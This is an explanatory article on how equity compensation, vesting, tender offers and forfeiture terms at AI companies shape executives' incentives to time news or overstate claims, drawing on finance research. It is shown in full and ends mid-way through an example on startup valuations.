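# How equity holdings shape executive incentives and public statements at AI companies

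## How shares, vesting and forfeiture work in a private company

A company that pays its executives and staff in equity gives them shares, or rights that may later turn into shares, on top of a salary or in place of part of it. Equity makes up much of what senior people earn at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI). Some of these people also speak publicly about how capable the technology is, how dangerous it may become and how governments should treat it.

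Equity can influence what people say publicly about a company because their statements may raise or lower the value of their holdings, and because the company may be able to cancel or freeze the equity of someone who criticises it. How much each matters depends on the contract and on whether the shares trade on a stock exchange. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November 2026, while OpenAI remains private.

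### Why companies pay managers in shares

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account of the problem that pay in shares addresses. It defines an agency relationship as one in which one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to perform a service and make some decisions on the principal's behalf. Shareholders are principals and managers are their agents. Their interests differ, so managers will not always do what shareholders want, which economists call the agency problem. Shareholders can pay to monitor managers, and managers can pay to guarantee their own good conduct, but some loss usually remains even when both do so.

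A manager who owns a whole company and spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office loses a dollar of their own wealth. Once outsiders have bought 5 percent of the shares, the same dollar costs the manager only 95 cents. In general, the owner of a fraction α of a company bears α of every dollar the company loses, so the temptation to spend this way grows as α falls. Jensen and Meckling thought it more important that a manager with a shrinking stake has less reason to do the tiring work of finding profitable new ventures.

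Paying managers in shares applies the same reasoning in reverse. A hired manager with no shares bears none of a fall in the company's value, while one who is granted shares bears a fraction α of it. Even a tiny fraction can matter. A person who owns 0.1 percent of a company worth $500 billion loses $5 million if a bad decision reduces the company's value by $5 billion.

The argument was about how managers use a company's resources, but it also applies to their public statements. A statement can change the company's value, and the manager receives the fraction α of that change whether or not the statement was accurate. Share pay brings the manager's interests closer to those of shareholders, but not to those of the people who hear the statement.

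### Founder shares, options and stock units

Founders usually hold actual shares from the start. *Stock Options of Adhesion* (Cable, 2025), a law-review article on startup pay, describes how they "buy" these shares when the company is worth almost nothing, often by contributing rights in the business plan. A founder whose shares vest over several years can elect, under section 83(b) of the US tax code, to pay tax at the outset on that very low value. Employees who receive options or stock units generally cannot make this election, because the law treats those as promises or opportunities to receive property later (KPMG, 2025).

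Early employees typically get stock options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets on the day of the grant, normally the share's fair market value that day. If the price is $10 and the share later reaches $50, the holder's gain is the $40 difference, called the "spread". If the share falls to $9.90, nobody would use the option. An option gives its holder no vote and no right to inspect the company's books until the holder exercises it by paying the price and taking the share.

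Larger private companies tend to switch to restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. The holder pays nothing for it, so an RSU for a $9.90 share is still worth $9.90. Facebook began the practice among startups in 2008, and Cable reports that companies now switch on average five and a half years after incorporation, at a valuation of about $1.05 billion.

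The type of instrument affects how much a holder gains from good news. In an example that Cable cites, a company might treat an option on 10,000 shares as equivalent to 2,500 restricted shares, because options are riskier. Once the share price is above the exercise price, a further rise of one dollar is worth $10,000 to the option holder and $2,500 to the holder of restricted shares. Until its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits, instead of ordinary shares.

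### Vesting, and a resignation after 18 months

Equity of this kind usually vests, meaning that the recipient comes to own it in instalments, generally on condition of staying at the company. In Cable's account, the standard startup clause runs for four years. A quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary of the start date, and one forty-eighth vests each month after that. The first anniversary is called the "cliff" because an employee who leaves or loses the job a day earlier gets nothing.

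Some AI companies have dropped the vesting cliff. OpenAI shortened its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which adds that xAI had made a similar change. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reports that the stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested. A cliff gives new hires a reason to avoid trouble, including open disagreement. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thought startups in general were unlikely to follow.

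In a hypothetical case, Rana joins a private AI company as head of policy and receives an option on 48,000 shares at $10 each, on the standard vesting schedule. Nothing vests until her first anniversary, when 12,000 shares vest, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. She resigns after 18 months with 18,000 vested, and the other 30,000 lapse. By then the board values each share at $50, so the lapsed part had a spread of $1.2 million and the vested part has a spread of $720,000.

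Rana could also lose her vested options on 18,000 shares if she cannot afford to exercise them. The usual contract gives employees who leave 90 days to exercise vested options before they expire. Buying the shares would cost her $180,000. Unless her options qualify for the favourable tax treatment that US law gives to "incentive" stock options, she would also owe income tax on the spread, which comes to $288,000 at an assumed rate of 40 percent. She would then need $468,000 in cash for shares that she may have no way to sell.

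Now suppose the company had given her 48,000 RSUs instead. After 18 months she has again met the time requirement for 18,000 of them, and she has no exercise price to pay. But private companies usually attach a second condition, and the units are then called "double-trigger" RSUs. *What Are Double-Vest RSUs* (2023), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the holder must work for the required time and the company must list on a stock exchange or be sold before the units expire, commonly five or seven years after the grant.

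In most plans, Rana keeps her 18,000 units after she leaves. If the company lists two years later at $80 a share, she receives stock worth $1.44 million and owes tax on it as wages. If the company is not listed or sold before the units expire, she receives nothing. Some companies also require the holder to be employed when the listing happens, in which case she would forfeit all 48,000 units by resigning.

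The second trigger exists for tax reasons. Without it, Rana would owe income tax as her units vested, with no market where she could sell the shares to pay it. Lawyers call this "dry" tax. The units have an expiry date because the tax is deferred only if there is a real risk that she will never receive the shares.

Acceleration brings vesting dates forward. A contract may provide for it when another company takes over the employer, when the employer dismisses the executive without good cause, or only when a dismissal follows a takeover. (The last arrangement is also called "double trigger", which is why Goodwin prefers "double-vest" for the RSUs.) With full acceleration on dismissal, Rana would keep the whole grant if the company fired her after 18 months, but only 18,000 units if she resigned. An executive with such a term therefore risks far less equity by making a remark that could get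 them fired than a colleague without one.

Cable observes that companies want uniform terms for equity awards and might allow small variations only to one or two senior employees. In a takeover, the standard plan he examines lets the board continue the awards, have the buyer replace them, pay holders the spread between the share price and the exercise price, or cancel options without payment. Buyers customarily at least pay the spread on vested options.

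### What a private company controls

A private company's shares have no public price, and their owner can't sell them in minutes, as the owner of listed shares usually can. The company controls most of the other ways to value and sell them.

In *Bargaining Inequality* (2022), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the legal scholar Anat Alon-Beck writes that employees of large private companies lack fair market valuations and financial statements, and that some employers make them waive the inspection rights they would have as shareholders. Valuations in the press usually overstate the value of employees' shares because they start from the price of preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. In one survey of Israeli startup employees that Cable cites, 66 percent could not say what percentage of the company their options represented.

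Private companies can also limit transfers of their shares. OpenAI (2025) warned in a public notice that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void. The notice counts a pledge as a transfer, so a holder also needs consent to use the equity as security for a loan. Anthropic (2026) similarly warned, nine months before its listing, that sales its board had not approved were void. Other companies rely on a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares at the price an outsider has offered. Founders Circle, an investment firm, advises companies to adopt broader restrictions because matching every offer would drain their cash.

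Shareholders can sometimes get around these limits. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that some investment vehicles sign side agreements with authorised shareholders, which a company can hardly police, and judged that Anthropic was unlikely to enforce its limits much before its listing. Under Delaware law, which governs many US companies, a company also needs a holder's agreement to impose new restrictions on shares the holder already owns. Still, an employee needs the company's cooperation to sell a large holding openly.

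The main lawful way for staff to sell shares while the company is private is a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers at a set price. Startups once made everyone, including founders and investors, wait for a listing or takeover before selling. That practice weakened in the years before Facebook's 2012 listing, and company-run sales have since become a regular part of pay. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

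OpenAI's offers show how much those choices matter. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to SoftBank at $210 each, but only if their grants were more than two years old, according to Fortune (2024). Entrepreneur reported that current staff could sell up to $10 million each and would have priority over former staff if the sale was oversubscribed. Newsio (2024) reported that in at least two earlier offers, the limit was $10 million for current employees and $2 million for former ones. In those offers, a person with $10 million of equity could sell all of it while employed but only a fifth after leaving. By October 2025, when more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of shares, the cap had reached $30 million and about 75 sellers hit it, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). Anthropic's 2026 offer was open to current and former staff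 with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

Although none of these rules mentions speech, a company with wide discretion over who can sell shares can retaliate against a critic by refusing to let them sell, without cancelling any of their shares.

Repurchase rights also give companies leverage over equity holders. Some contracts let the company buy back a holder's equity at "fair market value", a figure that may rest on the company's own valuation. OpenAI's older documents contained such a right, but the company said in 2024 that it would not enforce it. Even at a fair price, a forced sale deprives the holder of all later growth. If Rana had exercised her 18,000 options and the company bought her out at $50 before the listing at $80, she would miss out on $540,000.

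Cable is less worried about one-sided terms than most legal scholars. He thinks companies keep broad discretion because no contract can foresee everything, and that they mostly use it gently because the engineers they hope to hire would quickly hear about unfair treatment. The spread of RSUs and tender offers, both of which help employees, is decent evidence for this. But the protection is weakest for a lone critic, because colleagues who might object loudly when a company mistreats everyone at a takeover may never hear why one former employee was left out of a share sale.

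A listing gives shares a market price and many buyers, but a lock-up usually bars insiders from selling some or all of their shares for a period afterward. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes a staged lock-up in the company's prospectus. Non-founder directors, officers, and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, with further releases in December, January and February and after later earnings reports. Such a schedule lets holders work out in advance when the share price will start to determine how much cash they can get by selling.

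### Forfeiture and clawback

People often use "clawback" for any loss of equity, and that blurs the legal and practical differences between three events.

When Rana resigned, her 30,000 unvested options lapsed because she had not yet done the work that would have earned them. This forfeiture of unvested equity is routine. It also applies to founders and others with restricted stock. They already hold their shares, but if they miss the vesting conditions, the shares go back to the employer without payment, as the accounting firm RSM explains.

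Forfeiture of vested equity is harsher. The company would cancel the 18,000 that Rana had already earned, perhaps because the grant's terms penalise her for joining a competitor or for breaking a non-disparagement clause (a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully). The US Code of Federal Regulations (2025) has a separate tax provision for people who have paid tax on vested property and then forfeit it. Whether a company can legally cancel vested equity depends on the state and on the reason.

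A clawback is the recovery of something a person has already earned or received. If Rana had sold her shares and the company then demanded the proceeds, that would be a clawback. She would have to hand over money, so the company may have to sue to get it. In a forfeiture, the company only has to strike an entry from its own records, and the person affected may have to sue to reverse it.

Before its stock market listing, the games company Zynga decided that some employees stood to make too much from their grants. According to press accounts that Cable summarises, managers told them to give up part of their equity or be fired and lose everything still unvested. This is the best-known "clawback" in Silicon Valley, but in the terms used here it was a threat to make employees forfeit unvested equity. It relied on the employer's power to dismiss them, which an employer has even when the grant contains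 no penalty for anything an employee says.

### Two routes from equity to speech

The first route is the price incentive, the reason to speak or stay silent that comes from a statement's effect on the value of one's equity:

gain = stake × change in company value

An executive who owns 0.5 percent of a company worth $20 billion has a stake worth $100 million. If the executive's confident forecast about the next product raises the company's value by 2 percent, that stake gains $2 million. The executive avoids a loss of the same size by staying silent about a fault whose disclosure would lower the company's value by 2 percent. It is not always clear beforehand whether a statement will raise or lower the value. A warning that a system is dangerous might frighten investors, or it might persuade them that the system is powerful.

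The $2 million is only a paper gain until the executive can sell, and it may disappear if the forecast proves wrong before the next tender offer or the end of a lock-up. The executive therefore has more incentive to create short-lived hype when a sale is near than when it is far off. An executive who holds options may also benefit little from a small rise in the share value if the exercise price is far above the current value.

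The second route is the forfeiture threat, the reason to stay silent that comes from the risk of losing equity, or the chance to sell it, as a penalty for speaking:

expected loss = perceived chance of losing the equity × its value

Suppose a former researcher has $3 million of vested equity and believes that publishing a criticism carries a 10 percent chance of losing it. The expected loss is $300,000. If the equity is nearly all the researcher's savings, that figure understates the deterrent, because most people would pay more than $300,000 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing nearly all their savings.

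This formula depends on perceived risk. Employees can be deterred by a clause the company has never used if they think it might use it, but not by a clause they don't know about. Gentle enforcement of the kind Cable describes lowers the real risk, but it lowers the perceived risk only if employees know about it.

A person can face one of these pressures without the other. If the executive with 0.5 percent has fully vested shares that the company has no right to buy back, criticism of the company could cost the executive millions through the share price but cannot lead to forfeiture. The researcher mainly risks forfeiture, because a $3 million stake is only 0.0006 percent of a company worth $500 billion. If criticism reduced the company's value by $5 billion, the researcher would lose $30,000 through the share price, a tenth of the expected loss from forfeiture. Most criticism by a little-known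 former employee would not move the price.

Both formulas measure the size of an executive's financial incentive to speak or keep quiet, but they cannot show whether anyone acted on it. An executive with $100 million at stake may make an optimistic forecast because they believe it, and they have the same stake on days when they say nothing. A better test is whether companies release more good news shortly before their executives can sell shares.

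## Vesting dates and company news: evidence from listed firms

Even if companies publish more good news in the months when their chief executives sell shares, that alone would not show that the sales influenced the news. A CEO might decide to sell because the share price rose after the company announced a large contract. The records would look the same if the CEO had planned the sale first and delayed the announcement to coincide with it.

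*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) examines company news in the months when CEOs' equity vests. Toys "R" Us, for example, granted John Eyler 20,000 restricted shares in April 2004, half to vest after two years and the rest after three. This set April 2006 and April 2007 as vesting months long before anyone could know what news the company would have then. Across the study, stock took an average of 3.2 years to vest and options 3.6 years. If companies release more good news in vesting months than in other months, coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

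The method works only if CEOs tend to sell shares when their equity vests, and they do. They sold in the same month in 57 percent of cases when stock vested and 32 percent when options vested. A CEO with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to diversify. Many boards also require the CEO to keep a minimum holding of vested shares, so when more shares vest, the CEO can sell some and still meet the minimum.

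About 40 percent of vesting months fall in the first quarter, when companies also publish most of their annual results. Edmans and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for the calendar month, earnings announcements, shareholder and board meetings, and recent share performance.

### What companies announced in vesting months

The study covers 337,547 news items from 2002 to 2011. Vesting dates for the earlier years come from filings by S&P 500 companies, and those for grants made from 2006 onward come from a database of about 3,000 US companies. The study includes only news that came from the companies themselves, not journalists' stories.

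News counts as "discretionary" in the paper if the CEO could probably choose when to release it. Conferences and company presentations make up about a quarter of all items, while product announcements and news about clients make up about 7 percent each. Earnings announcements and annual meetings count as non-discretionary because rules or custom largely fix their dates. The classification is rough. For example, lawsuits count as discretionary, although the paper's examples for Wal-Mart include suits that other parties brought and announced. Such errors are more likely to hide a real pattern than to create a false one.

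The researchers also classified the tone of each item by counting its positive and negative words. The table shows how many more or fewer items companies released per month than they otherwise would have, after the adjustments.

| Type of news | Month before vesting | Vesting month | Month after vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discretionary | −0.14 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Positive | −0.02 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
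| Neutral | −0.03 | no clear change | −0.02 |
| Negative | −0.03 | no clear change | −0.02 |
| Non-discretionary | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Edmans and colleagues concluded that CEOs delay some news until the vesting month and bring other news forward into it. The increase in news during the vesting month supports this well, because only positive news increased. The drops in the neighbouring months are weaker evidence, because neutral and negative news fell too. Those months together also lost about three times as many discretionary news items as the vesting month gained, so shifting news into the vesting month can't fully explain the drops.

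The paper's best-known figure is that CEOs release 20 percent more discretionary news in months when they are likely to sell. The rise in the table is much smaller, at under 3 percent of the monthly average of 2.79 items. After the adjustments, vesting made a CEO only about 11 percentage points more likely to sell in a given month, so in most vesting months it did not change whether the CEO sold. The researchers assumed that vesting affects news only through expected sales, and attributed the whole rise to the minority of months in which vesting did change whether the CEO sold. This gives 0.57 extra items for each expected sale, or 20 percent of the average. If vesting also affects news in another way, 20 percent is too high.

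An earlier draft, *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2014), reported a 5 percent difference because it compared vesting months with the months before them. Edmans told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that an effect of this size was plausible because it was too small to alarm regulators or a board.

Two checks support the main result. The researchers found no effect when they shifted the vesting dates six months later. They also found none for options with an exercise price at least 5 percent above the share price. A CEO would have no reason to exercise those options and sell the shares.

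In another check, Edmans and colleagues adjusted for the months in which companies make new grants. Their estimate fell from 0.57 extra news items to 0.38 and narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. They needed this adjustment because companies often make grants in the same months each year, so old grants tend to vest when new ones arrive. CEOs have a separate reason to time news around a new option grant, since a low share price on that day gives them a lower exercise price. The estimate was also much larger for options (1.05 items) than for stock (0.23), so the effect may be weaker at AI companies that pay mainly in stock units.

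### Share prices and sales after the news

After a discretionary release in a vesting month, the share price rose over 16 days by 0.40 percent beyond what movements in the wider market would predict. After 31 days the gain had shrunk to 0.25 percent. The researchers think the news attracted buyers whose interest soon faded. Releases in other months had smaller effects: 0.29 percent after 16 days and 0.19 percent after 31.

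Trading also picked up in the first two days after a release, with the extra daily volume about ten times the size of a typical CEO sale. This helps a CEO with many shares to sell, because a large sale can push the price down and other investors may take it as a bad sign.

Half of the CEOs' first sales after a discretionary release came within five trading days, only slightly sooner than the seven days for non-discretionary news. Some companies let insiders trade only in short windows after major news, which would bunch sales together even if nobody timed the news. But the rise in news also appeared at companies that seemed to have no such policy.

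The CEOs' gains were modest. Equity worth $5.26 million vested for the average CEO each year, and 0.40 percent of that is $21,040. Edmans and colleagues point out that this is in the same range as the typical gain in illegal insider trading cases from the 1980s, about $34,000 in 2007 dollars, even though timing news this way is legal. They do not describe the practice as a major conflict between CEOs and shareholders as a group. It mostly hurts people who bought while the price was briefly high, and suppliers, staff or investors who made decisions before a delayed announcement came out.

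Outside scrutiny seemed to make little difference. The researchers tested whether the pattern was weaker at companies with more analysts, more institutional investors, more independent boards or stronger shareholder rights, and seven of their eight comparisons showed no clear effect. They suggest that boards may not object because the practice is legal and costs the company little.

### When an overstatement pays

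Moving a true announcement by a few weeks does a company little harm, but customers may later stop trusting a company that exaggerates. A small model shows when an executive would still gain from exaggerating. It adapts the reasoning in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), which deals with managers who give up good investments to make current earnings look better.

Suppose an executive will sell a fraction ω of a stake soon and keep the rest for the long run. The executive then cares about

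stake × [ω × today's price + (1 − ω) × long-run value]

where the stake is a number of shares and both values are per share. An overstatement raises today's price by g and lowers long-run value by c. The executive gains from it if ω × g is greater than (1 − ω) × c, which is the same as saying that

ω > c / (g + c)

A hypothetical executive holds one million shares at $100 each. Exaggerating what the next product can do would raise the price by $5 now. Once customers found out, the company's long-run value would be $2 a share lower than if the executive had told the truth. The executive would break even by selling 2/7 of the shares, or about 29 percent, at the inflated price.

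If the executive plans to sell 10 percent soon, the overstatement brings in an extra $500,000 on 100,000 shares and costs $1.8 million on the other 900,000, for a net loss of $1.3 million. If the executive plans to sell 40 percent, the same overstatement brings in $2 million and costs $1.2 million, for a net gain of $800,000. The two cases differ only in how much of the stake the executive is about to sell.

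The example leaves out the executive's conscience and the risk of punishment. An expected legal penalty of $1 million would turn the $800,000 gain into a loss. News timing is different because c is close to zero, so almost any planned sale makes a short-lived price rise worthwhile.

In Stein's model, managers exaggerate even though investors see through it. If investors expect every executive in this position to exaggerate by $5 a share, they take $5 off whatever value an executive claims. If an executive then tells the truth, the shares trade $5 too low. Exaggerating therefore still raises the price by $5 a share compared with honesty, and the company still loses the $2.

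Investors in the vesting-month study seem to have been less alert than those in Stein's model. They reacted more strongly to news in vesting months than in other months, although a sceptical market should have reacted less strongly. Edmans and colleagues also found no sign that investors discounted news from CEOs who had released unusually large amounts of it in earlier vesting months. One likely reason is that companies disclosed vesting schedules in the footnotes of filings, where few people would look.

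### Investment, buybacks and takeovers

If short-term incentives affect only the timing of announcements, they do little harm. Two further studies looked for effects on more expensive decisions.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, measured how much of a CEO's equity vested in each quarter between 2006 and 2010. When the amount rose by one standard deviation, growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment fell by an annualised 0.2 percent of the company's assets. At the median company, that meant $1.8 million less investment a year. In quarters when more equity vested, companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance and to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. The CEOs' share sales clustered just after that guidance.

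The cuts may not have been harmful, since CEOs might usually spend too much and worrying about the share price would make them drop wasteful projects. But other costs did not fall relative to sales, as they should have if the CEOs were becoming more disciplined in general. Boards might also have arranged for equity to vest when they expected good investment opportunities to run out. However, the result held when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old, and few boards could forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. Still, nobody can observe what the cancelled projects would have earned, so the study can't show that the cuts reduced the companies' value.

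*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) therefore examines share buybacks and takeovers. A buyback benefits the remaining shareholders if the company buys its shares cheaply and hurts them if it overpays, and the share price over the following years shows which happened. Takeovers have a clear announcement date and are large enough to affect a company's returns for years.

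In an average month, 24.5 percent of the companies bought back shares. A one standard deviation rise in vesting equity added 1.2 percentage points to that share. The same rise added 0.2 points to the chance of announcing a takeover, which was normally 5.7 percent. More vesting equity also went with lower later returns relative to the market, by 0.44 percent in each of the first two years after a buyback and by about 0.25 percent in each of the first two years after a takeover announcement.

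These differences are small, but they count against the usual defence of buybacks, which is that management thinks the shares are undervalued. CEOs tended to sell their own shares soon after announcing a buyback, although a CEO who believed this would have had good reason to wait.

The paper's most vivid example is the software company Bazaarvoice, which bought its rival PowerReviews in June 2012. Executives had written in internal messages that the deal's purpose was to eliminate their main competitor. Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The US Department of Justice brought an antitrust case in January 2013 and forced the company to sell PowerReviews, and the shares fell below $7. Investors who bought at $20 had heard about the merger's benefits but had not seen those messages. The example does not show that the executives bought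 PowerReviews in order to sell their shares.

### The size of the stake, and who sets it

These studies all concern equity that a CEO is about to sell. Older research measures how much a CEO's total wealth depends on the company's value. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that a CEO's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, mostly because of the shares the CEO owned. Economists call this figure pay-to-performance sensitivity.

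Jensen and Murphy thought $3.25 was too little to make CEOs look after shareholders' money. But at that rate, a CEO can still gain a lot from a single public statement. The confident forecast in the earlier example, which added 2 percent to the value of a $20 billion company, would make the CEO $1.3 million richer.

Boards granted executives far more equity during the 1990s. In *Pay without Performance* (2004), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried doubted that boards did so simply to improve incentives on shareholders' behalf. They argued that executives have considerable power over their own pay because CEOs influence who sits on the board, and directors who want to keep their seats have little to gain from bargaining hard. In their view, the main limit on pay is the anger that an obviously excessive package would cause, which encourages companies to pay in forms that outsiders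 find hard to value or understand.

If Bebchuk and Fried are right, CEOs may influence how soon they can sell as well as how much they receive. Their main proposal was to make executives hold their equity for the long term, which lowers ω in the model. Some of this has since become official advice. As Edmans and colleagues note, the UK's corporate governance code raised the minimum vesting period for executives from three years to five in 2018. A year later, the US Council of Institutional Investors suggested vesting periods of up to ten years, continuing after the executive has left.

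A CEO with influence over the board could also have influenced the vesting dates, which is a possible objection to the vesting-month method. But to produce these results, the CEO would have needed to know years ahead which month would bring good news. Choosing a month that is busy with news every year would not be enough, because the researchers adjusted for the calendar month and for scheduled events.

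### Does equity pay lead to misreporting?

It is a bigger step from well-timed news to false accounts, and researchers disagree about whether equity pay leads executives to take it.

Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) found that equity holdings encourage at least the milder forms of earnings manipulation. For each CEO, they calculated how much a 1 percent rise in the share price would add to the value of the CEO's shares and options, and compared that gain with salary and bonus. A CEO with $100 million of equity and $1 million in salary and bonus would gain $1 million from such a rise, equal to a year's cash pay. They also examined accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash payment. Companies need accruals, but managers can also use them to make a year look better than it was. Companies whose CEOs stood to gain more from a rise in the share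 price, relative to their cash pay, made more use of accruals that their business did not seem to explain. In years when accruals were high, CEOs also exercised unusually large numbers of options, and insiders sold large amounts of stock.

Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, found no such link for more serious misconduct. They looked at corrected accounts, enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shareholder class action lawsuits (Larcker, 2009, *CEO Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*). Companies whose CEOs had stronger equity incentives were no more likely to have these problems, and some results suggested they were less likely.

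The two studies differ mainly in how they make comparisons. A young software company may give its CEO far more equity than an electricity supplier does, and it may also face harder accounting questions, such as when to count the revenue from a three-year contract. Comparing the two companies could make equity look like the cause of a problem that comes from the type of business. Bergstresser and Philippon used regression, which adjusts for such differences across the whole sample but relies on assumptions about how each one affects the result. Armstrong and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They estimated how strong each CEO's incentives were likely to be, given the company and its circumstances, and then compared CEOs with similar estimates but different actual incentives.

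Matching makes the comparison fairer, but only on characteristics that researchers can observe. The study tested how easily a hidden difference could have changed its result. It could do little about undetected misconduct, because a company that misstates its accounts and is never caught looks honest in the data.

The studies also measured different things, so both could be right. Managers can use accruals to make a year's results look better without breaking any rule, whereas a restatement or an enforcement action usually means something went badly wrong. Equity pay could plausibly encourage this use of accruals but have little effect on serious misconduct, which carries much heavier penalties.

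The two studies may also disagree because both measured incentives from a CEO's total holdings, while in the model, how much the executive will sell soon matters more. In the example above, doubling the stake to two million shares would double both the gain and the loss from an overstatement, so a larger stake would not make an unprofitable overstatement profitable. (It could if the only thing holding the executive back were a fixed penalty.) Edmans and colleagues make a similar point about the conflicting results, and cite studies that connect fraud and misreporting with stock and options that have already vested.

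*The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, a later paper by Armstrong, Larcker and other co-authors, examines how options affect risk-taking. An option holder benefits fully when the share price soars but loses nothing more once it has fallen below the exercise price. Options can therefore make an executive more willing to take risks, including the risk of misreporting. The researchers found that this effect predicted misreporting better than the simple link between wealth and the share price did. According to a Knowledge at Wharton article about the research, looking only at that link is not enough.

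The evidence does not support treating a large shareholding as a sign of dishonesty. A large sale planned for the near future is a better reason for caution, though the vesting-month effects are averages over thousands of companies and are weak evidence about any one executive.

### What researchers cannot repeat at a private company

The news sample ends in 2011, and the sample of buybacks and takeovers ends in the mid-2010s, both before the current wave of corporate claims about AI. The studies also cover listed companies, and much of their design would not work at a private company such as OpenAI.

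Private companies have no daily share price, so nobody can check whether a product announcement raised a company's value by 0.40 percent and whether the gain had faded a month later. They may get a new valuation only when they raise money or organise a share sale. That valuation reflects months of product launches, revenue growth and changes in the wider market, so no one can isolate the effect of a single interview. Private companies also have no daily trading volume to study.

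Researchers studying private companies would also lack records of executives' grants and sales. Executives of listed US companies report both to the SEC on Form 4, a public document from which Edmans and colleagues got most of their information about when CEOs sold. Executives of private companies don't file these reports. Outsiders sometimes learn about a sale from the press, but they rarely learn how much a particular executive sold.

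Even with full records, vesting dates would be of little use at private companies. They were useful in studies of listed companies because CEOs there can sell soon after their equity vests. At a private company, an executive whose shares vest in March may have no one to sell them to until the next tender offer. Researchers could use the date of the tender offer instead, but management chooses it, often only a few months ahead and with a good idea of what the company is about to announce. A company might hold a sale just after a successful launch because buyers are keen then, so researchers would again struggle to tell whether the sale influenced the news or the news influenced the timing of the sale.

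Researchers could still count a private company's announcements before each tender offer, sort them by tone and see whether good news increased. But a company may have held only a handful of tender offers, while the vesting-month study used 111,903 monthly observations. An increase in good news before two or three offers could easily be chance.

Most of these obstacles disappear gradually after a company lists. SpaceX and Anthropic now have daily share prices, and their top executives must report their trades. But for the first months, a lock-up determines when insiders can sell, and a company agrees its terms shortly before listing, when it already knows much of what it plans to announce. Some of Anthropic's lock-up release dates also follow earnings reports, so it will be hard to separate the effect of a coming sale from the effect of the results. The full method requires grants that vest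 on dates the board fixed years earlier, in shares that the holder can sell the day they vest.

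## Founders' claims in private fundraising, and the Nate prosecution

The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman writes in *Private Company Lies* (2020) that startups typically raise money every 12 to 24 months. Their shares usually get a new price in these rounds. The founder negotiates each round with a few investors, who get most of their information about the company from the company itself. What the founder tells them about the product can change the price of every share, and there is no daily trading to correct that price.

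### How a founder gains without selling

In the earlier model, an executive gained from an overstatement only by selling enough of their stake before the truth came out. The founder of a private company can gain without selling any shares, because in a funding round the company sells new ones. If the new investors overpay, the existing shareholders, including the founder, keep more of the company.

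Suppose a founder owns 40 percent of a startup that is really worth $70 million and needs another $30 million. Investors who know this will want 30 percent of the enlarged company. The founder's stake falls to 28 percent of a company now worth $100 million, or $28 million. If the founder convinces the investors that the startup is already worth $120 million, their $30 million buys only 20 percent. The founder then keeps 32 percent, worth $32 million. The founder gains $4 million and the other existing shareholders gain $6 million, all at the new investors' expense.

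Investors partly protect themselves by buying preferred shares. If another company buys the startup, they can usually either take back their original investment first or convert to ordinary ("common") shares. In a sale at $100 million, the misled investors would take back their $30 million instead of a fifth of the price, $20 million. The founder would get 40 percent of the remaining $70 million, or $28 million, the same amount as without the overstatement. In a large enough stock market listing, however, preferred shares usually convert automatically, so the founder would still gain from the overstatement.

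This protection does not cover shares that the founder sells during the round. The founder keeps that cash whatever happens to the company. Pollman reports that late-stage startups commonly let selected employees sell shares as part of a funding round, and warns that such deals create opportunities for deception.

Founders also have ordinary reasons to sell shares. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2019), in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Non-Diversifiable Risk*, found that founders who run venture-backed companies earn relatively little cash in the early years. Much of their wealth sits in one risky company. Their cash pay rises significantly once the company has a product it can sell, well before any listing or takeover. This gives founders another financial reason to announce a working product early, though the directors who set their pay can usually see more of the product than outsiders can.

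Pollman puts more weight on the pressure to survive. Startups often lose money for years, and many operate close to insolvency. If a funding round fails, the founder's stake may be worth nothing, so a desperate founder risks little long-term value by exaggerating.

### Headline valuations and common shares

Press reports usually value a private company by multiplying the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares, including options and shares set aside for future staff. This "post-money" valuation treats common shares as if they had the same protections as the newest preferred shares.

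In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) built a model to estimate what each type of share in a company is worth. They calculated what the newest shares would pay if the company was eventually sold or went public at any given value. They then found the present value of the company at which investors had paid a fair price for those shares, and used it to value the other shares.

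Their main example is the payments company Square, which raised $150 million in October 2014 by selling "Series E" preferred shares at $15.46 each. Square had 388 million shares in total, counting options, so its headline valuation was

$15.46 × 388 million = $6.0 billion

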